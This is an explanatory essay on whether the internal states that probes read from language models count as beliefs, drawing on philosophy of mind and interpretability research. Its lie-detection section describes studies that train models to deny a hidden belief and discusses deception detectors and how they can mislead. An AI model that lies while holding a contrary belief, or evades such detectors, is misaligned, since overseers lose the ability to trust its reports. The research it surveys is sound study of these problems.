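# Whether the internal states that probes find in language models can count as beliefs

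## What a probe reads, and what would make it a belief

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. A probe for truth, for example, takes the numbers for a sentence and returns a probability that the sentence is true. Researchers often describe this result as the model's belief about the sentence, but philosophers and computer scientists dispute that description.

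### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through many layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps inside each layer. First, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that in "New Orleans is in" the numbers for "in" come to reflect "New", "Orleans" and "is". A small neural network then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. In this example, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write text, the program picks a likely token, appends it to the input and runs the process again.

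An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In real models, the list has thousands of entries and exists only while the model processes a text. The weights, which persist between texts, are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Further training then adjusts the weights to make answers that people rate highly more likely.

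People go on believing things they are not thinking about. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of believing that Paris is the capital of France while asleep. He expects a neural network to hold such standing beliefs in its weights and its current judgments in its activations. A truth probe reads activations, so even a very successful one seems better placed to detect a judgment than a standing belief.

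### A probe worked through by hand

Many truth probes are linear, which means that they weigh each entry of the activation and add up the results. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes, all of them linear. Several use logistic regression, a standard statistical method whose formula is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

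Here h is the activation. The list w and the number b belong to the probe and are separate from the language model's weights. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the sigmoid converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers collect activations for many sentences labelled true or false, then adjust w and b until p is high for the true ones and low for the false ones, leaving the language model unchanged. The probe receives only h, not the sentence, and Herrmann and Levinstein compare its task to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim they are considering.

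Take an invented case in which activations have only two entries. Suppose training has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and that the sentence "The evening star is a planet" gives the activation h = (1.2, 0.4). Then

w·h + b = 2 × 1.2 + (−1) × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p = sigmoid(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

Another sentence, with activation (0.3, 0.9), would score −0.8, for a probability of about 0.31. If true sentences generally lie further along w in activation space than false ones, w is called a truth direction.

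If the probe does about as well on sentences outside its training set, the activation carries information correlated with truth. Information is used here as Yetman (2025) defines it in *Representation in large language models*, where one variable carries information about another when knowing its value reduces uncertainty about the other. Someone who knows only that half of the sentences are true has one bit of uncertainty about each. If the probe is well calibrated, so that about 82 in every 100 sentences with this score are true, reading the score reduces that uncertainty to about 0.69 bits.

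That finding is real but modest. The 0.82 is the estimate of a probe fitted to labels that people supplied, and it need not be the model's own degree of confidence. Also, h might contain the information without any later layer using it. And any property that correlated with truth in the training sentences could have produced a similar w.

### Storing, supposing and believing

To decide whether a probe's output reflects a belief, we have to establish whether the model's internal state represents anything, what it represents, and whether the model takes that content to be true. These questions are easy to confuse because an output labelled "true" or "false" seems to settle all three at once.

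Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that naturalistic theories have converged on two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must reliably carry information about some feature, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. Yetman illustrates why use matters with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveller uses only the information about the streets, so on Yetman's account the map represents only the streets. A probe by itself tests whether a state carries information. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the output changes appropriately.

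Representation also has to allow for mistakes. Suppose both flies and bees trigger a cell in a frog's brain. If the cell represents whatever causes it to fire, its content is "fly or bee", and it can never be wrong. The usual solution is to define content by function. Evolution, or training in the case of a language model, selected the state for tracking one thing, so the state is in error when something else triggers it. Millière and Buckner describe how one might look for such an error when a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe reads "plural" from the activation, and shifting the activation to "singular" corrects the verb, that is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject.

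Even if a state passes all these tests, it is still unclear what it represents. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) notes that "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" might fit a set of labelled sentences nearly as well as "true" does. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) acknowledges the same problem with commonly held beliefs. The worry has some experimental support, since *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that early truth probes failed to generalise in very basic ways.

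A finer version of the problem comes from the philosophy of language. "The evening star" and "the morning star" both refer to the planet Venus. The logician Gottlob Frege called the object an expression stands for its reference, and the way the expression presents that object its sense. Because the two expressions differ in sense, a person can accept that the evening star is a planet while doubting that the morning star is. Two activations might likewise concern the same planet but differ in what a believer would be committed to. A score of 0.82 for the evening star does not show which of these the probe has picked up.

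Believing something also involves taking it to be true. Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. An attitude is a way of relating to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it. The same proposition can be the object of different attitudes. A person can suppose that it is raining, to work out that a match would then be off, without believing it. Someone who does believe it takes an umbrella. A printed almanac stores the proposition that the evening star is a planet but has no attitude to it. Chalmers stresses that the difference between attitudes matters greatly in AI, since a system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different condition from one that has a war as its goal.

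Language models routinely process claims without endorsing them. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models the premise that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is actually red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what colour the cup is. A model has to keep track of both colours to give both answers, so finding "the cup is blue" in its activations would show very little about which colour it takes the cup to be.

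Friedman and Duede add a harder distinction, between belief and what the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A planner might accept that the contractor will be late and schedule accordingly, while expecting the work on time. To tell the two apart, one varies the evidence and the practical stakes. Belief should change with the evidence but not with the stakes alone, whereas acceptance shifts with the stakes. A classifier trained on sentences labelled "true" and "false" seems unlikely to pick up that difference, and Friedman and Duede think that designing a suitable dataset would itself be a research project.

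### Where the disagreement lies

Probes might find beliefs in language models because tracking the truth helps in predicting text. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore take seriously the hypothesis that models internally mark sentences as true or false and use the mark in choosing what to output. Sceptics reply that a language model only predicts sequences, but this confuses what training rewards with how the trained system earns the reward. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, yet it produced humans who track the truth, at least in some domains. The analogy shows only that truth-tracking is possible, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have nothing belief-like inside. They set four standards for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested linear probes against these standards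 and found the results encouraging. They argue that models can hold propositional attitudes on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, an undemanding form of the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles.

Others think belief requires more than this. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat internal representation and dispositions to act as separate matters, and a probe provides direct evidence only of representation. In Millière and Buckner's summary of the position, the evidence for representations is strong, but answers that shift from prompt to prompt cast doubt on stable beliefs. Some critics would also require consciousness or understanding. Chalmers proposes to avoid these requirements with "generalized" propositional attitudes, which a system can have without a mind. A thermostat then plausibly has them too, since it represents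 one temperature and aims at another. This sense of "belief" may be enough for researchers who want to predict a system's behaviour, but it implies much less than most readers will assume.

Philosophers in a third tradition attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour. Donald Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs from conduct alone, and Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" takes a similar approach. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by treating it as a rational agent that has them. A probe could then supply evidence about belief, but having a belief would not require any particular internal state.

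Herrmann and Levinstein grant that belief in general may not need an internal representation of truth. They look inside language models because the usual behavioural methods seem not to work on them. One of these methods pays people for honest forecasts. Someone who reports probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − x² if it turns out false. If the person's real degree of belief is q, the expected payment changes with x at the rate 2(q − x), so it is highest when they report q. A language model cannot collect the money and may not care about it, but researchers can inspect its activations.

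This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) offered models hypothetical bets anyway, and also asked them for probabilities and practical decisions. In the most capable models, a single number inferred for each case predicted these different answers well. They set aside whether being predictable in this way is all that belief amounts to, so their result does not settle the philosophical question. But it does suggest that behavioural evidence is less thin than Herrmann and Levinstein supposed.

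### Why lie detection depends on the answer

Much of the work on truth probes aims to catch models that deceive, so researchers have to say what they mean by "belief". *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. By this definition, a model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes that the sky is not green. The training might instead have made it believe that the sky is green, or given it a reflex with no belief behind it.

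Testing a lie detector requires correctly labelled examples, and the right label for a false answer depends on whether the model believes it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that a prompt meant to induce a lie can sometimes appear to change what the model believes, in which case the false answer was honest. A common workaround is to label replies by the model's behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This is a sensible stand-in, provided the model's ordinary answer expresses a belief and the model still holds that belief when told to deceive.

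Even with correct labels, a probe may detect something other than its intended target. One control in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) used inserted replies that made no relevant claim, so whether the model was lying could not vary. The probes still distinguished between the instructions behind those replies.

Cooney and colleagues point out that checking the belief directly is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it states is already a form of lie detection. They partly avoid this problem by training models to write out a hidden belief in their visible reasoning, for instance that the user is female, and then deny it in the answer. They acknowledge that this method favours detectors that read the reasoning.

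How much it matters whether a detector picks up beliefs depends on how the detector is used. An auditor who uses it as one tool among several can leave the question open, because it can be useful even if it responds only to something that tends to accompany lying. The question matters more if a safety argument rests on the claim, at 95% confidence, that a model does not believe it has some dangerous goal. Cooney and colleagues judge that current detectors are far from supporting claims that strong.

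## Functional criteria: defining belief by what a state does

Someone who believes that the bakery closes at five probably learned it from a sign or another person. If she wants bread, the belief makes her set out in time, and if she hears that the buses are slow, it makes her set out earlier. Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a belief because it has causes and effects like these. On this view, the material doesn't matter, so a pattern of activations could be a belief, just as a pattern of firing neurons could. But functionalists disagree about which causes and effects a belief needs, so whether a language model's internal states qualify depends on which criteria one adopts.

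### Three versions of the role

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, observe that functionalism does not settle whether an AI system has beliefs until someone specifies the role.

Minimal functionalism, which Mendozza and Søgaard cited in favour of attitudes in language models, is one of the less demanding functional criteria. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief illustrates how little such a view might require. He proposed that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that, under such a minimal definition, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs, provided it responds to changes in its environment in ways that promote its goals.

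Common-sense functionalism defines the role of belief by what everybody already knows about it. David Lewis's 1972 procedure for this is to collect the platitudes of everyday psychology, replace the mental words with variables, and look for states that fit. In a very short version, there are states x and y such that rain in plain view normally causes x, a soaking normally causes y, and x and y together normally cause a person to open an umbrella. The state that fits x is the belief that it is raining, and the state that fits y is the desire to stay dry. A serious list would be far longer and would cover how beliefs combine, how they change in response to evidence and how long they last. Someone would also have to decide how closely a state must fit the list to count as a belief.

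Psychofunctionalism takes the role that defines belief from the science of human minds. Suppose psychologists found that human beliefs always pass through a certain memory process before they guide action. A psychofunctionalist could include that process in the role, and a language model without it would then have no beliefs, even if its states did everything else that beliefs do. Critics, following Ned Block, call the view chauvinistic because it makes the way human minds are built the standard for all minds.

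A state might appear when a model reads a true sentence, affect the model's answers, support simple inferences and vanish when the text ends. It would probably fill the minimal role and part of the common-sense role, but not the psychofunctional one. Three philosophers who each defined belief by a different one of these roles could therefore agree about every experiment on this state and still disagree about whether it was a belief.

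### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein define belief by its role, partly for practical reasons. They want a state that functions as a belief inside the model and that researchers can measure and use. A state can meet each of their standards more or less fully.

Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. If we credit a model with beliefs, their truth should help explain why it performs well. If its internal states distinguished truths from falsehoods poorly and this made no difference to its performance, calling those states beliefs would not help us explain that performance. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on false text might reasonably believe falsehoods. They decided against it because it is very hard to say which falsehoods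 a model should believe when it has been trained on most of the good text on the internet.

The main weakness of accuracy as a criterion is that researchers can test it only on settled facts, where truth and expert agreement coincide. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on simple factual statements, almost none of them negated, and reported high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and got 81–83% on scientific facts. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised it only to 53–60%. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

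These probes also violate coherence, the requirement that the decoded beliefs be roughly consistent with each other. Degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score about the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". A method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and". Herrmann and Levinstein base this requirement on standard theories of rational belief and on the ordinary expectation that a measurement shouldn't change with the wording. They add that if the scores were inconsistent, we wouldn't know what the model believed.

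Researchers can test coherence without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea to train probes without labels. If p⁺ is the probe's score for a sentence and p⁻ its score for the negation, training minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

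The squared bracket penalises scores that don't add up to 1. The other term penalises scores near 0.5, because otherwise a probe could score every sentence 0.5 and incur no penalty. But a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one also incurs no penalty, even though its scores don't depend on truth at all. Levinstein and Herrmann got almost exactly this result. At one layer of LLaMA 30b, the average score was 0.99 for plain sentences and 0.01 for negated ones, and accuracy was 57%. They had rescaled the activations as Burns and colleagues recommend, which was supposed to prevent the probe from detecting negation. So a probe can satisfy this form of coherence almost perfectly and still be inaccurate.

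More varied sentences would help, but Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that they would help enough, since many properties other than truth are also coherent. Their best example is truth in some other possible world. The sentences true in a fully specified fictional world obey every law of logic, although many are false, so no test of logical coherence could exclude this property. Another of their examples, "true and easily verifiable", seems weaker. An obscure truth and its negation both lack this property, so a probe for it would score both near 0 and the scores would not add up to 1. A coherence test that included obscure facts could therefore exclude it.

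Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A model would fail it if the truth direction in its activation space for statements about cities were the opposite of the one for statements about numbers. The standard is openly pragmatic, because researchers most want to know what a model believes when they don't know the answer themselves, and for that they need a probe that works outside the subjects they trained it on. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases where the truth direction differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

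Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that fails uniformity could still track truth in different ways for different kinds of sentence. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They also expect the verdict to change as methods improve, since a decoder adapted to each kind of sentence might find a pattern that a probe using a single direction misses. Passing the uniformity test wouldn't be enough to establish belief either, because a direction for "widely accepted" might carry over from sentences about cities to sentences about numbers as well as one for truth.

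The last standard, use, requires the model to draw on the state when it computes its output, in a way that suits a belief. Both everyday psychology and decision theory treat belief as something that guides action. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a state might fail this standard, using a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Suppose the activations merely recorded the moves, and the probe had learned to compute the position from them using the rules. The probe would then decode the board very well even though the model didn't represent it. To rule this out, researchers have to edit the activation and see whether the model's next move changes to match.

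For belief, the right change in output is harder to specify. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, after which the model should give worse advice about rain. But a liar and an honest speaker can use the same true belief to say different things. Unless researchers know what else affects a model's output, they may find that a state affects it but be unable to tell whether the state is acting as a belief.

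Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly say that neither accuracy nor coherence is sufficient on its own. They are less explicit about uniformity and use, and describe their limits instead. Accuracy concerns what the state responds to, coherence concerns its relations to other states, and use concerns its effects, so these three standards describe a functional role. Uniformity is a different kind of standard. It mostly concerns what researchers can measure, and neither minimal nor common-sense functionalism requires it.

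The four standards don't include stability over time, though common sense expects it of beliefs. People keep most of their beliefs from one day to the next and revise the rest when they learn something. Herrmann and Levinstein leave stability for later work because philosophers dispute whether rationality requires it and probing methods aren't yet good enough to measure it. A state could therefore meet all four standards but last only as long as the model takes to process a sentence, which would make it a judgment rather than a standing belief.

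### Working without preferences

In decision theory, a person's choices are the evidence for her beliefs. If she chooses to receive a dollar if P is true rather than a dollar if Q is true, she presumably thinks P is more likely. Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and others developed this idea into representation theorems. If a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions, there are probabilities and utilities on which she always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Those probabilities are her degrees of belief, and they can be inferred from her choices alone.

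Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that language models have preferences to start from, so they start with a candidate internal state and ask whether it behaves like a belief. The theorems guarantee coherence by assuming consistent choices, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein test whether the state is coherent. They also require accuracy. The theorems don't, so they apply even to someone who is certain that the earth is flat, as long as his bets are consistent.

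Their approach gives researchers access to the activations and lets them return the model to exactly the same starting state before each question, which psychologists cannot do with people. But the state they find is not guaranteed to match the probabilities that would best explain what the model does.

### Harding's conditions

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding had already set out three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. She adapted them from familiar requirements: the pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

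Levinstein and Herrmann apply these conditions to truth using the example of an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. When he predicts that a price will rise, it falls, so his nephew forecasts the market by reversing his predictions. The nephew's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his own predictions. A probe's accurate outputs might likewise not be the model's beliefs, because the probe is trained to be correct, however it transforms the activation.

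Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information criterion to their accuracy criterion, and her use criterion to their own use criterion. They see no need for a separate condition about misrepresentation, since a state that marks sentences as true or false can always mark one wrongly. Their other two criteria, coherence and uniformity, have no counterpart in Harding's list.

A state can carry complete information about something and still be inaccurate as a belief. If an uncle's forecasts of whether prices will rise or fall are always wrong, reversing them always gives the right answer, yet as beliefs they are as inaccurate as possible. A probe's training labels determine which end of a direction is labelled "true". To find out which end the model treats as true, researchers have to intervene on that direction. They therefore need to test accuracy and use together, on the same direction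 with the same sign.

### Whether a next-word predictor can have beliefs

Some critics think no such test is worth running. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow others, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. He allowed that it stores knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does, and people who say Wikipedia knew where Burundi is don't mean it literally. Emily Bender and colleagues had similarly argued in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together without reference to meaning.

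Levinstein and Herrmann argue that tracking truth may be a means to prediction. They support this with decision theory, in which an agent that cares only about utility still needs probabilities to choose well. Similarly, an investor may care only about profit, but it would be absurd to conclude that she has no beliefs about companies, since she uses those beliefs to make her profit.

Like the comparison with natural selection, the investor example shows only that beliefs are possible. The investor had beliefs from the start, so her case shows that beliefs are useful to someone who has them, not that every system under pressure to succeed will acquire them. Levinstein and Herrmann cite evolutionary models in which forming beliefs isn't advantageous, and they conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

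Another reason for caution is that prediction rewards truth only indirectly. Suppose 60% of writers complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 40% with "Sydney" (the figures are invented). Training penalises a model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model that gives the two cities 0.6 and 0.4 has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has an average penalty of 1.85. The best predictor therefore matches what people write, including their mistakes. Knowing the truth still helps, because writers often know it too, but so does knowing what a particular kind of writer gets wrong. A model could predict well by tracking what different writers say, without any general representation of which statements are true.

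Experiments offer better support than the analogy does. In the Othello study, probes read the contents of all 64 squares with an error rate of 1.7%, and when Li and colleagues edited the decoded position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Goldstein and Levinstein also report work by Shai and colleagues, who trained models on sequences from processes with hidden states. The activations came to be arranged like the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those states. In these cases, training on prediction alone produced an internal record of the states underlying the sequences.

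Both settings are favourable, though, because the position of the pieces determines which moves are legal, whereas a writer can get the facts about Australia wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, and are unsure whether following them requires a model of the world. Levinstein and Herrmann leave a related question open, since a sceptic could grant that models keep track of something like truth and still deny that the states involved are about the world in a way that lets them be true or false.

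### Representation first, then action

Goldstein and Levinstein address that sceptic in the 2026 version of their paper. They take five conditions from several theories of representation, rather than defending a single theory, and argue that language models satisfy them all. A representing state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and come from a process of selection. They count training as selection, even though it doesn't work on random mutations as evolution does.

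The structure condition is much weaker alone than together with the others. After seeing examples that used only northerly and easterly directions, GPT-3 could answer questions about south and west, which suggests that it had some map of how directions relate. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against inferring too much from such findings. Structures resemble one another in countless ways, so a match may be a coincidence, or may arise because both structures resemble a third one that actually explains the system's success. Williams thinks a match can ground representation only if the system exploits it and this explains the system's success at a task. Goldstein and Levinstein also accept that structure alone doesn't fix what a state represents, so on both accounts the case for representation rests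 heavily on evidence of use.

They consider the overall evidence for representation strong, but they are much less confident that models have the dispositions to act that belief also requires. Their main worry is that, as already mentioned, answers shift with the wording of the prompt. They offer two possible replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might underlie the varied answers, in which case a model that contradicts itself is lying.

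Neither reply is very satisfying. If every conversation creates a new believer, there are still beliefs, but they last only as long as the conversation. The appeal to lying needs independent evidence of what the model believes, which is what is in dispute. Goldstein and Levinstein present both replies as ideas to develop and call the data inconclusive. They think the question will be easier for philosophers who identify beliefs with internal representations than for those who attribute beliefs based on behaviour, because researchers can inspect a model's internal states completely.

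Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss Grace Helton's argument that beliefs must be revisable. Helton holds that a person ought to revise a belief when faced with strong evidence against it, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. It follows that a state the system can't revise in response to such evidence isn't a belief. A deployed model's weights are normally frozen, so it may seem to have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do learn from the text in front of them, and that their activations change as they do so. This answer covers only the beliefs active during a conversation, whereas Chalmers expected to find a model's standing beliefs in its weights. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that, on Helton's premises, whatever the frozen weights store might guide action and inference without being belief.

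### Goals for the beliefs to serve

Stalnaker defines belief and desire together, so on his definition a model without desires has no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this consequence with a weaker requirement. They say that true beliefs should explain a model's skilful performance even if the model has no desires. That is a reasonable working assumption for people who build probes, but it changes the functional role that defines belief. A common-sense functionalist whose platitudes link belief to desire could reply that a state without desires to interact with is only part of a belief.

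A different answer is that some AI systems do have goals. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing and running software. These agents break a task into steps, test their work and change the plan when a test fails. Such an agent is naturally described as believing that the bug is in one file and wanting the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate to accept this description because users set the agent's goals, each session starts from scratch, and Raphaël Millière has argued that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt.

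The origin of the goals seems the least serious of these problems. Functionalism defines a state by what it does, not by where it came from, and an employee can form real beliefs about how to reach a target her manager set. Goals set by a user could even help test whether a state works as a belief. If it does, changing it should affect a model's answer differently when the model is trying to inform than when it is trying to mislead. Changing a state that only made the word "true" more likely would have the same effect in both cases.

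Only some designs have the blank slate. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent wrote its observations to a memory file and used them to plan the next day. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories, including common-sense functionalism.

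But the belief they mean is a sentence in the memory file. It persists when the agent isn't using it, and anyone with a text editor could change it without changing the language model's weights. A probe on the activations would detect, at most, how the model represents that sentence while processing it.

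## Judgment criteria and conceptual content

Functional definitions identify beliefs by their causes and effects. Another tradition starts from judgment, the act of taking something to be true. On this approach, a state is belief-like only if it is a judgment or results from one. A state could carry information about a sentence and influence what a model writes next without meeting this condition.

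### Grasping a thought and judging it

Frege used "thought" to mean what a sentence expresses. He distinguished grasping a thought, judging it to be true, and asserting it, which makes the judgment public. "Does the bakery close at five?" expresses the same thought as "The bakery closes at five", so anyone who understands the question has grasped that thought, but they can ask it without judging the thought to be true.

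A language model has to process the thought in both sentences to continue them sensibly, so decoding the thought from its activations shows at most that the model has grasped it. Suppositions offer a better test for judgment. Say a user writes, "Imagine that Paris is in Italy. What language do Parisians speak?" and the model answers "Italian". If the model judges anything about where Paris is, it should still judge that Paris is in France. A probe whose score for "Paris is in Italy" rises here is tracking what the text presents as true. If the score stays low, the probe is a better candidate for detecting a judgment.

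Philosophers disagree about what judging adds to grasping. Ball's *Judgment* describes judgment as a mental act, meaning that it exercises a mental capacity, and leaves open whether people do it voluntarily. It compares two accounts. According to Ernest Sosa, to judge is to affirm something in an attempt to answer a question correctly and competently. On this account, a runner who tells herself "you can do it" to boost her confidence is not judging, and neither is a quiz contestant who guesses, since the contestant is trying to be right without relying on any competence. On the other, simpler account, to judge is to activate a belief, whether new or already held.

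Sosa's account makes judgment hard to detect with a probe. If a model guesses well, a probe trained on the labels "true" and "false" may give its guesses and judgments similar scores. Researchers would also need a sign that the model distinguishes what it can answer reliably from what it can't. Its confidence in an answer may provide one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites studies that found internal features for such confidence.

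A probe might also fail to distinguish judging a claim true from approving of it. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a single internal axis that encodes both what is good and what is true. A probe that tracked this axis could give "The treatment works" a high score partly because it is good news. Researchers could check for this by comparing unwelcome truths, such as "The earthquake killed thousands", with pleasant falsehoods, such as "Every child in the world has enough to eat". If the pleasant falsehoods scored higher, the probe would be measuring something closer to general approval than to judgment of truth.

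### Judgments in activations, beliefs in weights

Chalmers expects to find judgments in activations and standing beliefs in weights, so a probe on activations detects a judgment at most. It may detect only a thought that the model has grasped but not endorsed.

People make many judgments on the spot rather than by activating a standing belief, so we can't always infer a standing belief from a judgment. Someone could make the judgment in Chalmers's example, that France has won more medals than Australia, by comparing the two totals for the first time. A model might do the same. Its weights would then store the totals but not the comparison, and since the weights don't change during a conversation, any belief the model formed by comparing the totals would end with the conversation.

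Chalmers wants to build "thought loggers", systems that record an AI system's attitudes as they occur. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgment, held with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Standing beliefs would be much harder to list. Anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so the list would never end. Of the solutions Chalmers considers, restricting the log to active judgments suits probes best.

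When a model's verdict depends on the prompt, Chalmers thinks the natural conclusion is that the model makes different judgments at different times. Suppose a probe scores a sentence 0.82 after one introduction and 0.31 after another. Both scores could accurately measure the model's judgments, but it would be a mistake to report either as what the model believes. To support a claim about standing belief, researchers would have to find the same judgment across many prompts, and ideally a change to the weights that reverses it in all of them.

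### Truth as belief's standard of correctness

Even a stable state that represents the world might not be a belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) grants for the sake of argument that models represent the world, and asks whether any of these representations are beliefs. It identifies beliefs by their standard of correctness, under which a belief is correct if it is true and mistaken if it is false. Someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant makes a mistake if she believes she is, even if the belief gives her more confidence in the kitchen, but not if she only imagines it.

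Hofweber and colleagues argue that a different standard applies to the states of a purely pre-trained model, which has learned only to predict text. The function of these states is to help the model match the probabilities in its training data. Truth may help with this, but a simplified and inaccurate picture of the world might work better than an accurate one, and it wouldn't be defective just because it was false. They conclude that pre-trained models as such don't generally have beliefs, even if they contain detailed models of the world.

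They think other models might meet the standard. Developers often fine-tune a model using people's ratings of its answers, and if raters favor truthful answers, training selects internal states partly because they contribute to such answers. Truth then becomes part of what those states are for. Connecting a model to a camera could have a similar effect, since its states would then respond to what is in front of the camera. Pre-training on text that developers chose because it was true could also work, but text that merely happened to be true wouldn't be enough, because the standard depends on what a state is supposed to do.

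Hofweber and colleagues raise doubts about their own examples. People who rate answers reward what they believe to be true, which may be false, and a camera records only how things look. Ratings also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant, so one would have to show that training selected a particular state because it contributed to truthfulness.

The argument against pre-trained models seems to prove too much. If a state's standard of correctness came only from the final goal of the process that produced it, human beliefs wouldn't have truth as their standard either, since natural selection favored reproduction. The usual reply is that a part can have its own function within the larger process. The heart's function is to pump blood, although selection preserved hearts because they helped animals reproduce. By the same reasoning, a state in a pre-trained model could have the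 function of tracking which city a tower is in, because that is how it improved prediction. Hofweber and colleagues show that success at prediction doesn't automatically make truth a state's standard, but they don't show that it never does.

If they are right, a probe alone could not establish that a state is a belief. Suppose a truth direction separates true from false sentences equally well before and after fine-tuning, and affects the output in the same way. The state could be a belief after fine-tuning but not before, and researchers could tell only from the training history.

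This also affects how to interpret tests of coherence. Hofweber and colleagues argue that people ought to have consistent beliefs because the world they are trying to represent contains no contradictions. A pre-trained model learns from texts that contradict each other, so requiring it to be consistent would conflict with its task. Inconsistent scores would then not be a fault in a pre-trained model, but in a model fine-tuned for truthfulness they would mean that some of its beliefs were false.

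For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose to measure how strongly a model believes p from its answers to "Is it the case that p?" If a is the total probability it gives to affirmative replies and d the total for negative ones, its degree of belief is

a / (a + d).

Under this formula, a model that assigns probability 0.6 to affirmative replies, 0.2 to negative ones and 0.2 to refusals believes p to degree 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The formula excludes refusals because they may have nothing to do with how strongly the model believes p. In Frege's terms, it measures a disposition to assert rather than a judgment, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it won't work for a model that can lie. Lie detection therefore needs other evidence of what the model judges.

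### Thoughts made of concepts

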